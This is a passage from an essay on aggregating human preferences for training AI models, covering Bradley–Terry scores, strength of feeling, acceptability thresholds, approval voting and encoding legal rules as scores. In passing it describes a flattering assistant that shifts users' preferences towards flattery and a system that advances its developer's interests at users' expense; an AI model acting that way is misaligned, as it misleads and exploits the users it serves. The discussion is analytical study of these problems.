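Two of the three real datasets concern jokes and sushi, and preferences between chatbots' replies may depend mostly on quality. Nobody has tested whether the balance between the two terms is similar for contested AI behaviour. Researchers could do so with a dataset such as Community Alignment, by fitting scores to some of the responses and checking the predicted vote shares on the rest. They would run this check separately for prompts where people disagree about what an assistant should do.

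## Strength of feeling and group structure that pairwise votes omit

Pooled votes don't show how much each person stands to gain or lose from a response, or which opinions are held by the same people. A model that predicted every vote share perfectly would still lack this information, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not supply it.

### A majority with little at stake

Suppose 51% of people prefer response A to response B and gain 0.1 from getting it, while the other 49% prefer B and gain 0.9. If everyone votes for the response they prefer, A wins. But the average benefit across the whole public is 0.051 for A (0.51 × 0.1) and 0.441 for B (0.49 × 0.9), more than eight times as much. A pairwise model fitted to these votes scores A 0.04 higher than B. With β at 0.01 and both responses equally likely before training, the trained assistant would give A in 98% of conversations.

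Maskin defends the Borda count by treating the number of options a person ranks between A and B as a sign of how strongly they prefer one to the other, but when people compare only two responses, there are no options in between to count.

Real voters are less consistent than this, and how inconsistent they are partly reflects how strongly they feel. Someone who gains a lot from B will pick it nearly every time, while someone who barely prefers A will often pick B by mistake or on a whim. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry curve applied to their own gain, A's supporters pick A 52% of the time and B's supporters pick B 71% of the time, so B wins with 59% of the vote.

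Noise doesn't always give the right answer, because the curve flattens as feelings get stronger. To pick a response 59% of the time instead of 50%, a person has to gain 0.36 more from it. To pick it 99% of the time instead of 90%, they have to gain 2.4 more. Both changes add nine points to the response's share of that person's votes, so votes understate the strongest feelings. Two publics can therefore cast identical votes while differing in which response benefits them more:

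| Public (illustration) | Share of votes for A | Average gain from A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A | 54.4% | 0.18 |
| 60% pick A nine times in ten, 40% pick B 99 times in 100 | 54.4% | -0.52 |

If a developer knew that everyone felt the same, they could read the gain of 0.18 from the curve. When people differ, the votes fit both rows. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of publics exist for any curve that isn't a straight line. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that average benefit is the best target for a single assistant serving different types of people, but that aiming at it requires more information about who cast the votes. Theorists have bounded how much benefit a developer can lose without that information, but more votes won't remove the loss.

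### Whether strength can be compared between people

These calculations assume that a gain of 0.9 to one person is nine times as large as a gain of 0.1 to another. A long-standing objection is that nobody can know this. People who always choose what they prefer make the same choices if we multiply all their gains by the same positive number. If we divide the gains of B's supporters by ten, they still vote for B, but A's average benefit (0.051) is now higher than B's (0.044).

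One reply is that rough comparisons are often enough. In the original example, B comes out ahead unless we have overstated its supporters' gains, relative to those of A's supporters, by a factor of more than 8.6. People often make comparisons of this size. Few would doubt that a user asking for help during a panic attack has more at stake than one who would like a shorter recipe. The reply is weaker for basic income, where people on both sides may sincerely believe that the stakes are high.

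Refusing to compare strengths of preference also has a drawback. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 1977 result by d'Aspremont and Gevers, who traced Arrow's theorem to the assumption that people's preferences are only rankings, with no strengths to compare. If strengths are comparable, a developer can rank responses by average benefit. That ranking has no cycles, and adding a clumsy rewording of B doesn't change the order of A and B.

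A developer could instead set everyone's scale by rule, with 0 for the response a person likes least and 1 for the one they like most. With two responses, this makes every preference equally strong, so each response's average benefit equals its share of the vote, and A wins by 51 to 49. Majority voting therefore gives the same result as assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake. That may be a fair way to treat people, but it gives someone who hardly cares as much influence as someone with a lot to lose.

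Some people accept that strength of feeling can be measured but object to counting it. Elections give each citizen one vote however strongly they feel, and a rule that rewards intensity gives people a reason to exaggerate. It could also give power to people with strong feelings about what others may read. A developer can address the last worry by counting only what users gain or lose from the answers they receive themselves. The comparison with elections is incomplete, because democracies usually protect minorities from severe losses through rights and courts, and a reward model has no equivalent.

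Strength of feeling matters even to people who reject maximising average benefit. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everybody a benefit of 2, while another gives half the public 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits together, ranks the first response higher (2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). Anyone who wants to protect people from large losses also has to know how large the losses are. The objections are good reasons to distrust small differences in average benefit, and claims of strong feeling that people can make without giving anything up. They are less convincing reasons to ignore a large difference in what people have at stake.

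### Opposed camps and scattered opinions

Pooling votes also discards the information about which votes came from the same person. Suppose half the public orders three responses A, B, C and the other half orders them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50, as it would if all six possible orders were equally common. The fitted model gives the three responses equal scores in both cases, so it can't distinguish two opposed camps from scattered opinion.

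The difference matters to a developer. With the two camps, letting users choose between A and C gives everyone their favourite, and if the assistant can give only one response, B is an obvious compromise because nobody ranks it last. With scattered opinion, a choice between A and C leaves a third of people without their favourite, and a third rank B last. A developer can't even tell from the votes which response is the compromise, because if the camps ranked the responses B, A, C and C, A, B, each pair would still split evenly but A would be in the middle.

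| Public (illustration) | Each pair | Favourite of the three: A / B / C | Of those who prefer A to B, share who prefer B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, B, C and half C, B, A | 50/50 | 50% / 0% / 50% | 100% |
| Half B, A, C and half C, A, B | 50/50 | 0% / 50% / 50% | 0% |
| All six orders equally common | 50/50 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 33% |

Asking people the same question twice wouldn't help here, because everyone in all three publics has a fixed opinion.

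Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, give a more general version, in which each person's benefit is a weighted sum of a response's features. If half the public has one set of weights and the other half has the exact opposite, every possible pair splits 50/50, whatever the two halves disagree about. All responses have the same average benefit, because one half's gain is the other half's loss. But some responses please one half at the other's expense, while others leave both indifferent, and single votes can't distinguish between these two kinds of response.

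### Two publics behind one leaderboard

A clear ranking can hide opposed camps, just as a tie can. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe two publics that compare six AI models, named a to f. One public is polarised, with 60% of people ranking the models from a to f and 40% ranking them from f to a. The other is varied, with ten equal-sized groups that each rank the models in a different order. For every pair of models, exactly 60% of people in each public prefer the alphabetically earlier one, so a Bradley–Terry leaderboard ranks the models from a to f in both cases.

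Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the varied public, a is the favourite of 50% of users, b of 30% and c of 20%, so everyone finds their favourite. Model f is everyone's fourth choice. In the polarised public, 40% of users find only the three models they like least. Replacing c with f would give everyone in that public their favourite.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. A list of k models passes if, for every model left off the list, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the polarised public, the list of a, b and c fails because 40% of users prefer f to all three, which is above the limit of one third. A ranking passes if its top k models pass for every k, and any ranking that starts with a and f would pass here. The test is fairly lenient, since a top two of a and b also passes in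 the polarised public because 40% is below the limit of one half.

Haghtalab and colleagues' method for building a better ranking chooses a few models that suit many users, sets those users aside, and repeats the search for the rest. To produce a list of k models, it needs each user to make a number of comparisons roughly proportional to k. They prove that the share of users who prefer some omitted model to every model on the list is at most about 16/k. This guarantee is uninformative for lists of 16 or fewer models, because no share can exceed 100%. For complete rankings, the proven limit is four times as large.

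The method did much better in simulations. Haghtalab and colleagues created artificial users from votes on 20 models collected by LMArena, which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The users fell into 20 groups, one for each category of prompt, and the rankings in each group clustered around that category's ranking. When users within a group mostly agreed, the top four and top five of the Bradley–Terry ranking failed the stability test, while the new method's rankings passed at every length. This suggests that the problem can arise on a real leaderboard, although the groups reflected different uses of the models more than different values.

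The method also has to choose each pair based on earlier answers, so developers can't run it on votes they have already collected. It assumes that each user has a consistent order of preference. And it suits leaderboards better than assistants, because a leaderboard can show several models for users to choose from, while an assistant usually gives one response.

### Repeated questions and the option to abstain

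Surveys can recover some of the missing information by changing what they ask. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) combine repeated questions with an option to abstain. Repeated questions separate fixed disagreement from wavering, and the option to abstain shows how many people have no preference and would otherwise have been forced to choose. The paper proves that a survey needs both changes to measure both quantities.

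The measure of fixed disagreement is how often two different people disagree minus how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. It is 48 percentage points for Southtown, where opinions are fixed, and zero for Northtown, where they waver. The calculation assumes that people answer afresh the second time. If they remember and repeat their first answer, the measure counts wavering as fixed opinion.

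Measuring abstentions takes less data than measuring fixed disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many answers are enough to tell whether each quantity is above or below a chosen threshold. On scales from 0 to 1, if both quantities lie at least 0.2 from their thresholds, their formulas give about 240 answers with an option to abstain, 3,800 repeated pairs and 15,300 ordinary votes for 95% confidence on one question. These are cautious upper limits. In their simulations, 512 ordinary votes and at most 64 answers of each of the other two kinds were enough to reliably distinguish wavering, fixed disagreement and lack of preference. They suggest using repeated pairs for a small subset of the data and ordinary votes for the rest.

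### Two comparisons or the best of three

Finding out which opinions go together requires asking the same person about different pairs and keeping the answers linked. In the table of three publics, asking each person to compare A with B and then B with C is enough to tell the publics apart. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person can recover the full distribution of preferences, under three conditions:

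- each person's benefit is a weighted sum of a response's features
- everyone's set of weights has the same overall length (the square root of the sum of their squares)
- for every possible mix of features, the survey can find two responses that differ in just that mix

Under the same conditions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average benefit. If the questions cover all mixes of features evenly, the average of the mixes a person votes for is a multiple of that person's weights. Averaging everyone's votes then gives the average weights.

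The condition on length supplies information that votes alone lack, so this result is consistent with the earlier finding that votes don't identify average benefit. Suppose responses have two features and A differs from B only in the first. Someone with a weight of 0.1 on that feature must have a weight of 0.995 on the other, because the squares have to add up to 1. Someone with a weight of 0.9 on the first feature has only 0.44 on the other. Questions that trade one feature against the other reveal the difference. The condition therefore makes strength of feeling comparable between people by assuming that everyone cares equally overall.

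The second question adds little to the cost of a survey, since an anonymous code can link a person's answers. Finding suitable pairs of responses is much harder, for the same reason that Hollender and Kraiczy's evenly spread comparisons are hard to collect. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues reached similar conclusions for people whose choices are noisy.

A survey can also show three responses and ask for the best. With three responses and consistent voters, these answers and the ordinary pairwise votes together determine the whole preference profile. Anyone who prefers A to B but doesn't choose A as the best of the three must have chosen C, so

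share who order C, A, B = share who prefer A to B - share who choose A as best

For the two camps who order the responses A, B, C and C, B, A, this subtraction gives 50% - 50% = 0. For scattered opinion, it gives 50% - 33% = 17%, or one person in six. Repeating the subtraction with the letters changed gives the shares for two more of the six orders, and the first-choice shares then determine the other three.

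Halpern and colleagues describe a broader result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, who show that best-of-three choices are enough to recover essentially everything about a model of people's hidden benefits, if those benefits meet certain structural conditions. But respondents have to read a third response for each question, which is a real burden when the responses are long.

### Ratings and response times

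The most direct way to learn how strongly people feel is to ask them. Ge and colleagues note that people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, but easier to say whether a preference is strong or weak. They prove that one question of this kind per person can recover the whole distribution of preferences. The conditions are the same as for two comparisons, except that the survey must also control how far apart the two responses are. "Strong" must also mean the same thing to everyone. If B's supporters call any preference strong and A's supporters use the word only for extreme ones, the answers will exaggerate what B's supporters have at stake.

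Some developers already collect such answers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes HelpSteer2-Preference, which tested two ways of using them in a Bradley–Terry fit. One sets a larger target score gap for stronger preferences, and the other gives those preferences more weight. CoVal's rated criteria also provide information about strength. These methods add little time to a survey, but people who know how a company will use their answers can gain by overstating their feelings.

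Response times may reveal strength of preference without an extra question. Echenique and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches the boundary for one of them. The more the person prefers one option, the faster the evidence tends to build up and the sooner they decide. If we ignore the times, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry curve.

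The two publics that each gave A 54.4% of the vote would take different amounts of time to choose. With the boundary set at 1, the public whose members all lean slightly towards A would take 1.0 units of time on average, while the divided public would take about 0.6. B's supporters, who have the most at stake, would be the fastest, at about 0.4.

Echenique and colleagues turn this into an estimate of the average preference:

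average preference ≈ average of z × w(t)

Here z is 1 for a vote for A and -1 for a vote for B, and w(t) is a weight that depends on the response time t. They prove that with enough data the estimate approaches the true average, even if each person votes only once and anonymously. In their tests on simulated data and on choices between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later, the method did about as well as one given the boundary in advance. An estimate based only on choices had a bias that more data didn't remove.

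Response times are very easy to record, but the standard datasets for training language models don't yet include them. The main theorem requires everyone to have the same boundary, so a cautious person who thinks for longer could look like someone who cares less. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for differing boundaries and for the time people spend taking in the options. The second adjustment would matter a great deal when people compare AI responses, because they may spend several minutes reading two long answers and only a few seconds deciding between them.

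## From better and worse to acceptable and unacceptable

Someone who strongly prefers one response to another may still find both unacceptable. An assistant that sometimes declines requests needs an acceptability threshold that separates permitted responses from unpermitted ones. A developer can't find that threshold in a ranking or in the scores behind it, because people who agree on every comparison can still set the threshold in different places.

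### Scores without a zero

Adding the same constant to every Bradley–Terry score changes none of the predicted votes. Suppose a fitted model gives three responses scores of 0.5, 0 and -0.5. A rule that permits every response with a positive score would permit one of them, but it would permit all three if the developer added 100 to each score. Both sets of scores fit the votes equally well, so the votes can't justify a cutoff at zero.

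Developers still have to pick one set of scores. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) explains that many sets of parameters can make the votes equally probable, and adds constraints to select one. The worked examples so far required the scores to average zero. Unless all the responses tie, this puts some above zero and others below, even if the public finds them all excellent or all appalling.

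The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Ameli and colleagues assume that comparisons connect every item to every other, directly or through a chain. That assumption is realistic for a leaderboard, but people who judge AI responses choose between answers to the same prompt, so no chain links an answer about basic income to one about medication. A score of 2 for the first and 1 for the second doesn't show that the first is better. Dai and Fleisig note that developers nonetheless want one function that can score any prompt-response pair. Their own model has to assume that all such pairs are comparable.

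Using the same weights to score every prompt doesn't guarantee that a reward model's scores are comparable across prompts. Any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out of every comparison in the training data, so the votes don't determine it. Reinforcement learning works without it too, since adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the best trade-off between reward and penalty.

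Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, and people compare two sets of working instructions. Most people think the assistant should give neither, but 70% prefer the clearer set. Another user asks for a condolence letter, and most people would accept either of two drafts, with 70% preferring the warmer one. Both votes produce a score gap of 0.85, the logarithm of 0.7/0.3. If the scores for each prompt average zero, both winners get 0.42 and both losers get -0.42. A threshold at zero would permit the clearer instructions for spying and block the less warm letter, even though most people would accept it.

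Even a full preference profile does not determine which responses each person finds acceptable, because each person could draw the line above, below or between any of the responses they ranked. In the first 40/35/25 profile, 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, B, A. The table shows how many people would accept each response if everyone drew the line at the same position in their own ranking.

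| Where each person draws the line (illustration) | Accept A | Accept B | Accept C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below their first choice | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Below their second choice | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| Above all three | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every row has the same pairwise votes, with 60% of people preferring B to A, but in the first row more people accept A than B. In that row, a developer that permits whatever at least 40% of people accept would permit A but not B. No cut-off on the fitted scores could do this, because B has the higher score.

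### Asking people where the line is

Letting people declare a tie doesn't reveal the threshold of acceptability. In a model that Ameli and colleagues take from Rao and Kupper (1967), a judge declares a tie when the two responses seem to differ by less than a fixed amount. The chance of a tie depends only on the difference between the scores, so two terrible responses of equal quality tie as often as two excellent ones.

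A "both are bad" button adds some information about what people find acceptable. If people press it whenever they find both responses unacceptable, then a vote for A over B shows that the voter accepts A, but not whether they accept B. The developer has to keep "both are bad" answers separate from ordinary ties. Ameli and colleagues report that earlier work on Chatbot Arena counted a tie as half a win for each side, and counting "both are bad" the same way would discard the new information. This interpretation also assumes that everyone means the same thing by "bad", but one person may press the button for two dull answers and another only for two dangerous ones.

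The developer could instead compare every response with a fixed reference, such as declining to answer. The refusal gets a score of zero, and the assistant may give any response that scores higher. This works if declining is only just acceptable to everyone on every prompt, which is a strong assumption. Refusing to help someone during a panic attack may be unacceptable, so a response could score higher than the refusal and still be unacceptable. And someone who would prefer the assistant to stay out of politics may still find it acceptable for it to argue about basic income.

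A developer who uses this method should count the votes that directly compare each answer with the refusal instead of relying on the fit. The second cyclic profile showed that the fit can rank an argued answer above a refusal even when 60% of people prefer the refusal.

Approval votes measure acceptability directly. Each person says whether it would be acceptable for the assistant to give a response, and the response's score is the share who say yes. Adding a clumsy rewording of another response to the set doesn't change that score, provided people judge each response on its own merits.

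Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes an approval-based rule for controversial topics. People on each side of a debate say whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, not whether it is the answer they want. Among the answers with equal approval on each side, the assistant should give the one with the highest approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the public are on one side and 40% on the other. One answer gets approval from 90% of the larger side and 30% of the smaller, while a more careful answer gets 60% from both. The first answer has more approval overall, 66% against 60%, but under Stray's rule the assistant should give the second.

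Under strict equality, an answer that 80% of one side and 70% of the other approve would lose to the careful answer, even though the careful answer has lower approval on both sides. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously, and maximising the lower of the two figures would serve that goal better. Somebody has to decide which sides count. Stray would include positions that many people hold, and perhaps those that are consequential for many people, but finds it hard to say whether an assistant should present the case for a flat earth.

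Stray's rule also finds the best available answer, which may not be acceptable. On whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, Stray suggests that even the best answer might get only 20% approval from each side. A developer would still have to decide whether 20% is enough.

Graded verdicts keep more detail than a yes or no. In majority judgment, which Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki introduced in *A Theory of Measuring, Electing, and Ranking* (2007), voters grade each candidate in ordinary words, such as excellent, good, acceptable or reject. The candidate's result is its median grade, so at least half the voters gave it that grade or better. A voter who has already graded a candidate above the median can't raise the result by exaggerating, as they could if the result were an average. The method assumes that voters understand the words in the same way and don't grade candidates relative to one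 another. Someone who always calls the best of four responses "good" and the worst "reject" is only ranking them.

### How many people have to accept a response

When the public is divided, each of these methods also requires choosing how large a share of people must accept a response before the assistant may give it. Majority judgment sets that share at one half because it uses the median grade. Suppose 30% of people grade response X good, 25% grade it acceptable and 45% reject it, while 45% grade response Y good and 55% grade it acceptable. Both responses have a median grade of acceptable, although nobody rejects Y. Balinski and Laraki's tie-breaking rule would rank Y above X, but a threshold at "acceptable" permits both.

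A developer could require more than a simple majority to permit an answer. In the table above, if people accept their top two choices, a simple majority permits B and C, while a two-thirds requirement permits only B. If people accept only their first choice, neither requirement permits any answer, including a refusal if C is one, so the developer needs a fallback that the votes don't supply. A higher requirement protects people who object, but it also lets a smaller group block answers that everyone else finds useful.

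Counting everyone equally can hide who the objectors are. Suppose a joke mocks a group that makes up 5% of the public, and 90% of the group reject it, compared with 10% of everyone else. Overall approval is 86%, which meets even an 80% requirement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses choosing judges from the people a harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it. It also notes that where disagreement is serious, a developer might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. That would protect the group in this example, but it would also let one unusually sensitive person rule out almost anything.

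Small panels make any requirement unreliable when public support is close to the threshold. If 60% of the public accept a response, it should fail a two-thirds requirement, but it would pass in about 26% of random panels of 17 people, the average number who contributed to each CoVal prompt.

### What remains after training

Suppose the developer has drawn a line and found a way to score an unacceptable response well below the others. Reinforcement learning makes that response rarer without forbidding it. By the formula given earlier, training multiplies its odds by exp(-g/β), where g is the gap between its score and the rest. If the response starts at 20%, its odds are 0.25. With a gap of 3 and β at 1,

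odds after training = 0.25 × exp(-3) = 0.0124

which is a probability of about 1.2%, or one conversation in 81. The exponential never reaches zero, so no finite gap removes the response completely. Getting it down to one in a million would take a gap of 12.4.

Slocum and colleagues report smaller values of β as typical. At a β of 0.1, a gap of 3 would reduce the response's probability to about one in 40 trillion. But divided votes don't produce gaps that large. A 70/30 vote gives a gap of 0.85, and at the same β the response would still appear in about one in 19,000 conversations.

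These figures assume that the reward model scores the response correctly. If it mistakenly gives an unfamiliar response a high score, a lower β increases the effect of that mistake. Users can also write prompts that make an unacceptable response likely to begin with. If the response's probability starts at 99% instead of 20%, a gap of 3 with β at 1 only reduces it to 83%.

The missing zero also matters in training, which only shifts probability towards higher-scoring responses, as Halpern and colleagues describe, while the total stays at 100%. Suppose the assistant's only possible replies to the request about a partner's messages are the two sets of instructions, each equally likely at the start. Training with β at 1 changes their probabilities to 70% and 30%, so the user gets the clearer instructions more often, but the assistant still never declines.

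With an explicit limit, the developer instead checks each response before the user sees it, discards any that fail, and sends a refusal if none pass. Any response that the check correctly identifies as unacceptable then has zero probability of reaching the user, whatever its score.

But filters also make mistakes. For example, a filter might miss 5% of unacceptable responses and wrongly block 1% of acceptable ones. If 1.2% of the assistant's responses are unacceptable, about one in 1,600 of the responses users see will still be unacceptable, and 46% of blocked responses will be acceptable, because acceptable responses are so much more common. If training had already reduced unacceptable responses to one in 19,000, nearly every blocked response would be acceptable.

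So users may still see unacceptable responses under an explicit limit, but the limit sets a standard that other merits can't outweigh. With a single score, a response that loses three points for spreading a false rumour can regain them by being funnier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people willingly trade cost against comfort, but not for decisions that involve sharp moral dilemmas. A developer can also test a stated limit by measuring how often a filter makes each kind of mistake, and then decide which kind to reduce. Nobody chose the 1.2% as a tolerable risk; it resulted from a starting probability, a score gap and a value of β.

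### Whether being preferred makes a response acceptable

A response may not be right for an assistant to give even if a large majority accepts it. On what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the preferentist view, however, people's preferences do determine what is right. An assistant that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and one that serves many should satisfy their combined preferences. The view appeals partly because it is modest, since anyone who overrules what people want needs some authority to do so, and a technology company has little.

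The view also has a theorem behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that John Harsanyi proved it in 1955 from assumptions about consistency and agreement. If each person and the AI system choose consistently under uncertainty, people share the same beliefs, and the system respects every unanimous preference, then the system must act as if it maximised

U(x) = w_1 × U_1(x) + w_2 × U_2(x) + ... + w_n × U_n(x)

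where U_i(x) is person i's benefit from outcome x and w_i is a fixed weight. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, on the grounds that someone who didn't know which person they would be should treat every position as equally likely. Taken strictly, this leaves no independent role for an acceptability threshold, because the only thing wrong with a response is that another would bring a higher total. Pairwise votes are poor evidence of that total, as the 51/49 example showed, but a preferentist can treat this as a problem of measurement.

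Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the theory describes how to pursue preferences consistently but offers no way to judge whether those preferences are acceptable. They imagine a survey in which most users say they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. The answers measure what users would enjoy, which is different from what they would judge to be right after considering the law and authors' interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

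A preferentist could reply that the survey asked the wrong question, and perhaps the wrong people. A survey that included authors and asked whether assistants should copy their work might support the veto, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that everyone might prefer a veto on reflection. This is a fair answer to the example, but somebody still has to decide whose preferences count and which question to ask, and they can't decide that from the votes. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a similar point about proposals to exclude choices that people make because of addiction or bias. Deciding which choices to exclude requires a judgment about what is good for people, which a list of preferences doesn't contain.

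Preferences can also change. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current training methods for treating preferences as uniform and static. A user who has spent months with a flattering assistant may come to prefer flattery and then vote for more of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when preferences adapt to an addictive or oppressive environment, the new ones are no better informed than the old, so a developer has no good reason to satisfy the latest preferences rather than the earlier ones.

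Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for votes. When labellers say which of two responses is less harmful, they are applying a standard, and their votes are evidence of what it requires. On this reading, much of RLHF already trains assistants to follow the norms of a role, even though developers describe it as satisfying preferences. But if most labellers don't recognise an antisemitic trope, their votes will favour some responses that contain it, and so misrepresent the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate the norms for its role. A good assistant, they suggest, would help people make hard choices without deciding for them, and might refuse a request to harm someone else.

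Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, had already argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They criticise two popular goals, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, because neither adequately addresses the need to justify an AI system's actions to the people affected. They argue that principles from a fair process can provide that justification.

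*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) distinguishes four parties (the assistant, the user, the developer and society) and suggests that principles could settle how far each one's claims extend. Suppose a user asks for a funny story about a named neighbour, and 95% of readers prefer a version that invents an affair. The neighbour's claim against the spread of a false rumour doesn't get weaker as more readers enjoy the story, but a public vote would count the neighbour as at most one voter among thousands.

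*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2026) identifies a form of misalignment in which a system advances the developer's interests at users' expense. Pairwise votes can easily miss this, because the developer usually supplies both responses. If both steer the user towards a paid subscription, people can only choose the one they find more pleasant.

The difficulty for Gabriel and Keeling is the process, because even if people vote on the principles, someone still has to write the options and decide how large a majority is enough. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI (training a model on written principles) do not give morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* concludes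 that democratic procedures are harder to defend than people commonly think, and recommends combining expert judgment, public participation and institutional safeguards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on a limited set of norms more easily than on a scale for ranking every outcome. This is plausible, since people who disagree about basic income may well agree that an assistant shouldn't invent quotations. Where people don't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to. This is riskier, because a company could claim that people would agree to almost anything.

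The case for relying on claims rather than preferences is strongest when a response affects someone other than the user. If a user wants a shorter recipe, nobody else has a claim, and the user's preference is nearly all that matters. Many participants wanted OpenAI to allow tailored political messages. Its refusal is easier to defend on these grounds, because the rule protects the people those messages would target. By the same reasoning, OpenAI owes the participants it overruled a justification they can examine and dispute.

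## Whether a score can express a legal or regulatory standard

The law protects some claims, such as a neighbour's claim not to be defamed, no matter how many people want them ignored. A scalar score can rank lawful responses above unlawful ones if someone who knows which are lawful sets the numbers. Public votes are an unreliable way to set them because votes measure how many people prefer a response, and a large minority or even a majority may prefer an unlawful one.

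### Giving lawfulness the largest weight

Suppose a developer has a finite list of responses to a prompt, a preference score r for each, and a lawyer's verdict on which are lawful. Let L be 1 for a lawful response and 0 for an unlawful one. The combined score

s = r + K × L

puts every lawful response above every unlawful one as long as K is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest values of r. The order among the lawful responses stays as it was. Theorists call this strict or lexicographic priority, because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then by the second only if the first letters match.

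In the table, a user has asked for a funny story about a named neighbour, and the story that invents an affair is defamatory.

| Response (illustration) | Preference score r | Lawful? | Combined score with K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story that invents an affair | 1.2 | No | 1.2 |
| Funny story about a real habit | 0.3 | Yes | 3.3 |
| Dull story about a real habit | -0.4 | Yes | 2.6 |
| Refusal | -1.1 | Yes | 1.9 |

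The preference scores span 2.3 points, so a K of 3 is enough. If K were 2, the refusal would score 0.9 and rank below the rumour.

A new response can upset this order. For example, a funnier rumour with a preference score of 3.5 would rank above everything in the table. The developer can prevent this by mapping the preference scores to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, without changing their order. Any K above 1 then works, even for responses that nobody has seen. An assistant's replies also have a maximum length, so the number of possible replies is finite, though enormous, and a score with strict priority always exists in principle.

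A score may be unable to express a strict priority rule when the quantities being ranked vary continuously. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard proof in 1954. Suppose a developer ranks responses by legal risk, lowest first, and uses quality only to break ties, where both risk and quality can take any value from 0 to 1. At each level of risk, the best response must score higher than the worst, which leaves a gap between their scores. The gaps for different levels of risk can't overlap, because every response at a lower risk must score above every response at a higher one. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of risk would need its own fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

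This obstacle is smaller than it sounds, because a developer who rounds risk to the nearest percentage point has only 101 levels, which a score can handle. Few people would want the exact order anyway, since it would rank a refusal with no legal risk above an excellent medical answer with a risk of one in a million. A developer who wants a useful assistant has to choose an acceptable level of risk and treat everything below it as lawful, which turns L back into a yes-or-no verdict.

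That decision has to come before the weighting. If the developer instead multiplies K by the probability that a response is lawful, K sets how much legal risk can be traded for other qualities. With K at 3, ten percentage points of extra legal risk lower the score by 0.3 points, and making the response slightly funnier can offset that.

### Why votes don't supply the weight

Suppose 35% of people prefer an unlawful response to a lawful one. The fitted gap is log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. The lawful response ranks higher, but the gap is only about a fifth of the 3 points used in the table, and with a gap that small, the trained model can still give the unlawful response in some conversations. To produce a gap of 3, 95% of people would have to choose the lawful response. Strict priority also requires the unlawful response to rank below every lawful one, including those that hardly anyone likes. If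 60% of readers prefer the rumour about the neighbour to a refusal, a model fitted to those votes ranks the rumour higher.

Some of the 35% may not know that the response is unlawful, some may know and not care, and others may think the law is unjust. A developer might want to inform the first group, overrule the second and listen to the third, but can't tell them apart by their votes.

A developer could ask people which response is lawful instead of which they prefer, and treat their votes as evidence about the law. Condorcet's jury theorem describes when a majority vote is likely to be right. If each of 17 people is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 80% of the time, but this falls to 20% if each person is right only 40% of the time, and adding more people lowers it further. On a question such as whether a summary infringes copyright, many people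 are likely to make the same mistake, so a few qualified lawyers would probably be more accurate than a large survey.

### What legal standards contain

Even giving a rule a very large weight in a score may misrepresent how the rule works. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a binding rule gives people an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. For example, when a judge tells jurors to disregard a witness's remark, they should leave it out of their deliberations entirely rather than give it little weight.

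A score can usually reproduce the resulting choice, because a large enough K always outweighs the humour of a defamatory story. The difference appears when every available option breaks the rule. Suppose an assistant has only two possible replies, and both reveal a patient's diagnosis. The combined score picks the funnier one, because r still counts. On Raz's view, humour should not count here, and the choice should depend on something the rule doesn't exclude, such as which reply reveals less.

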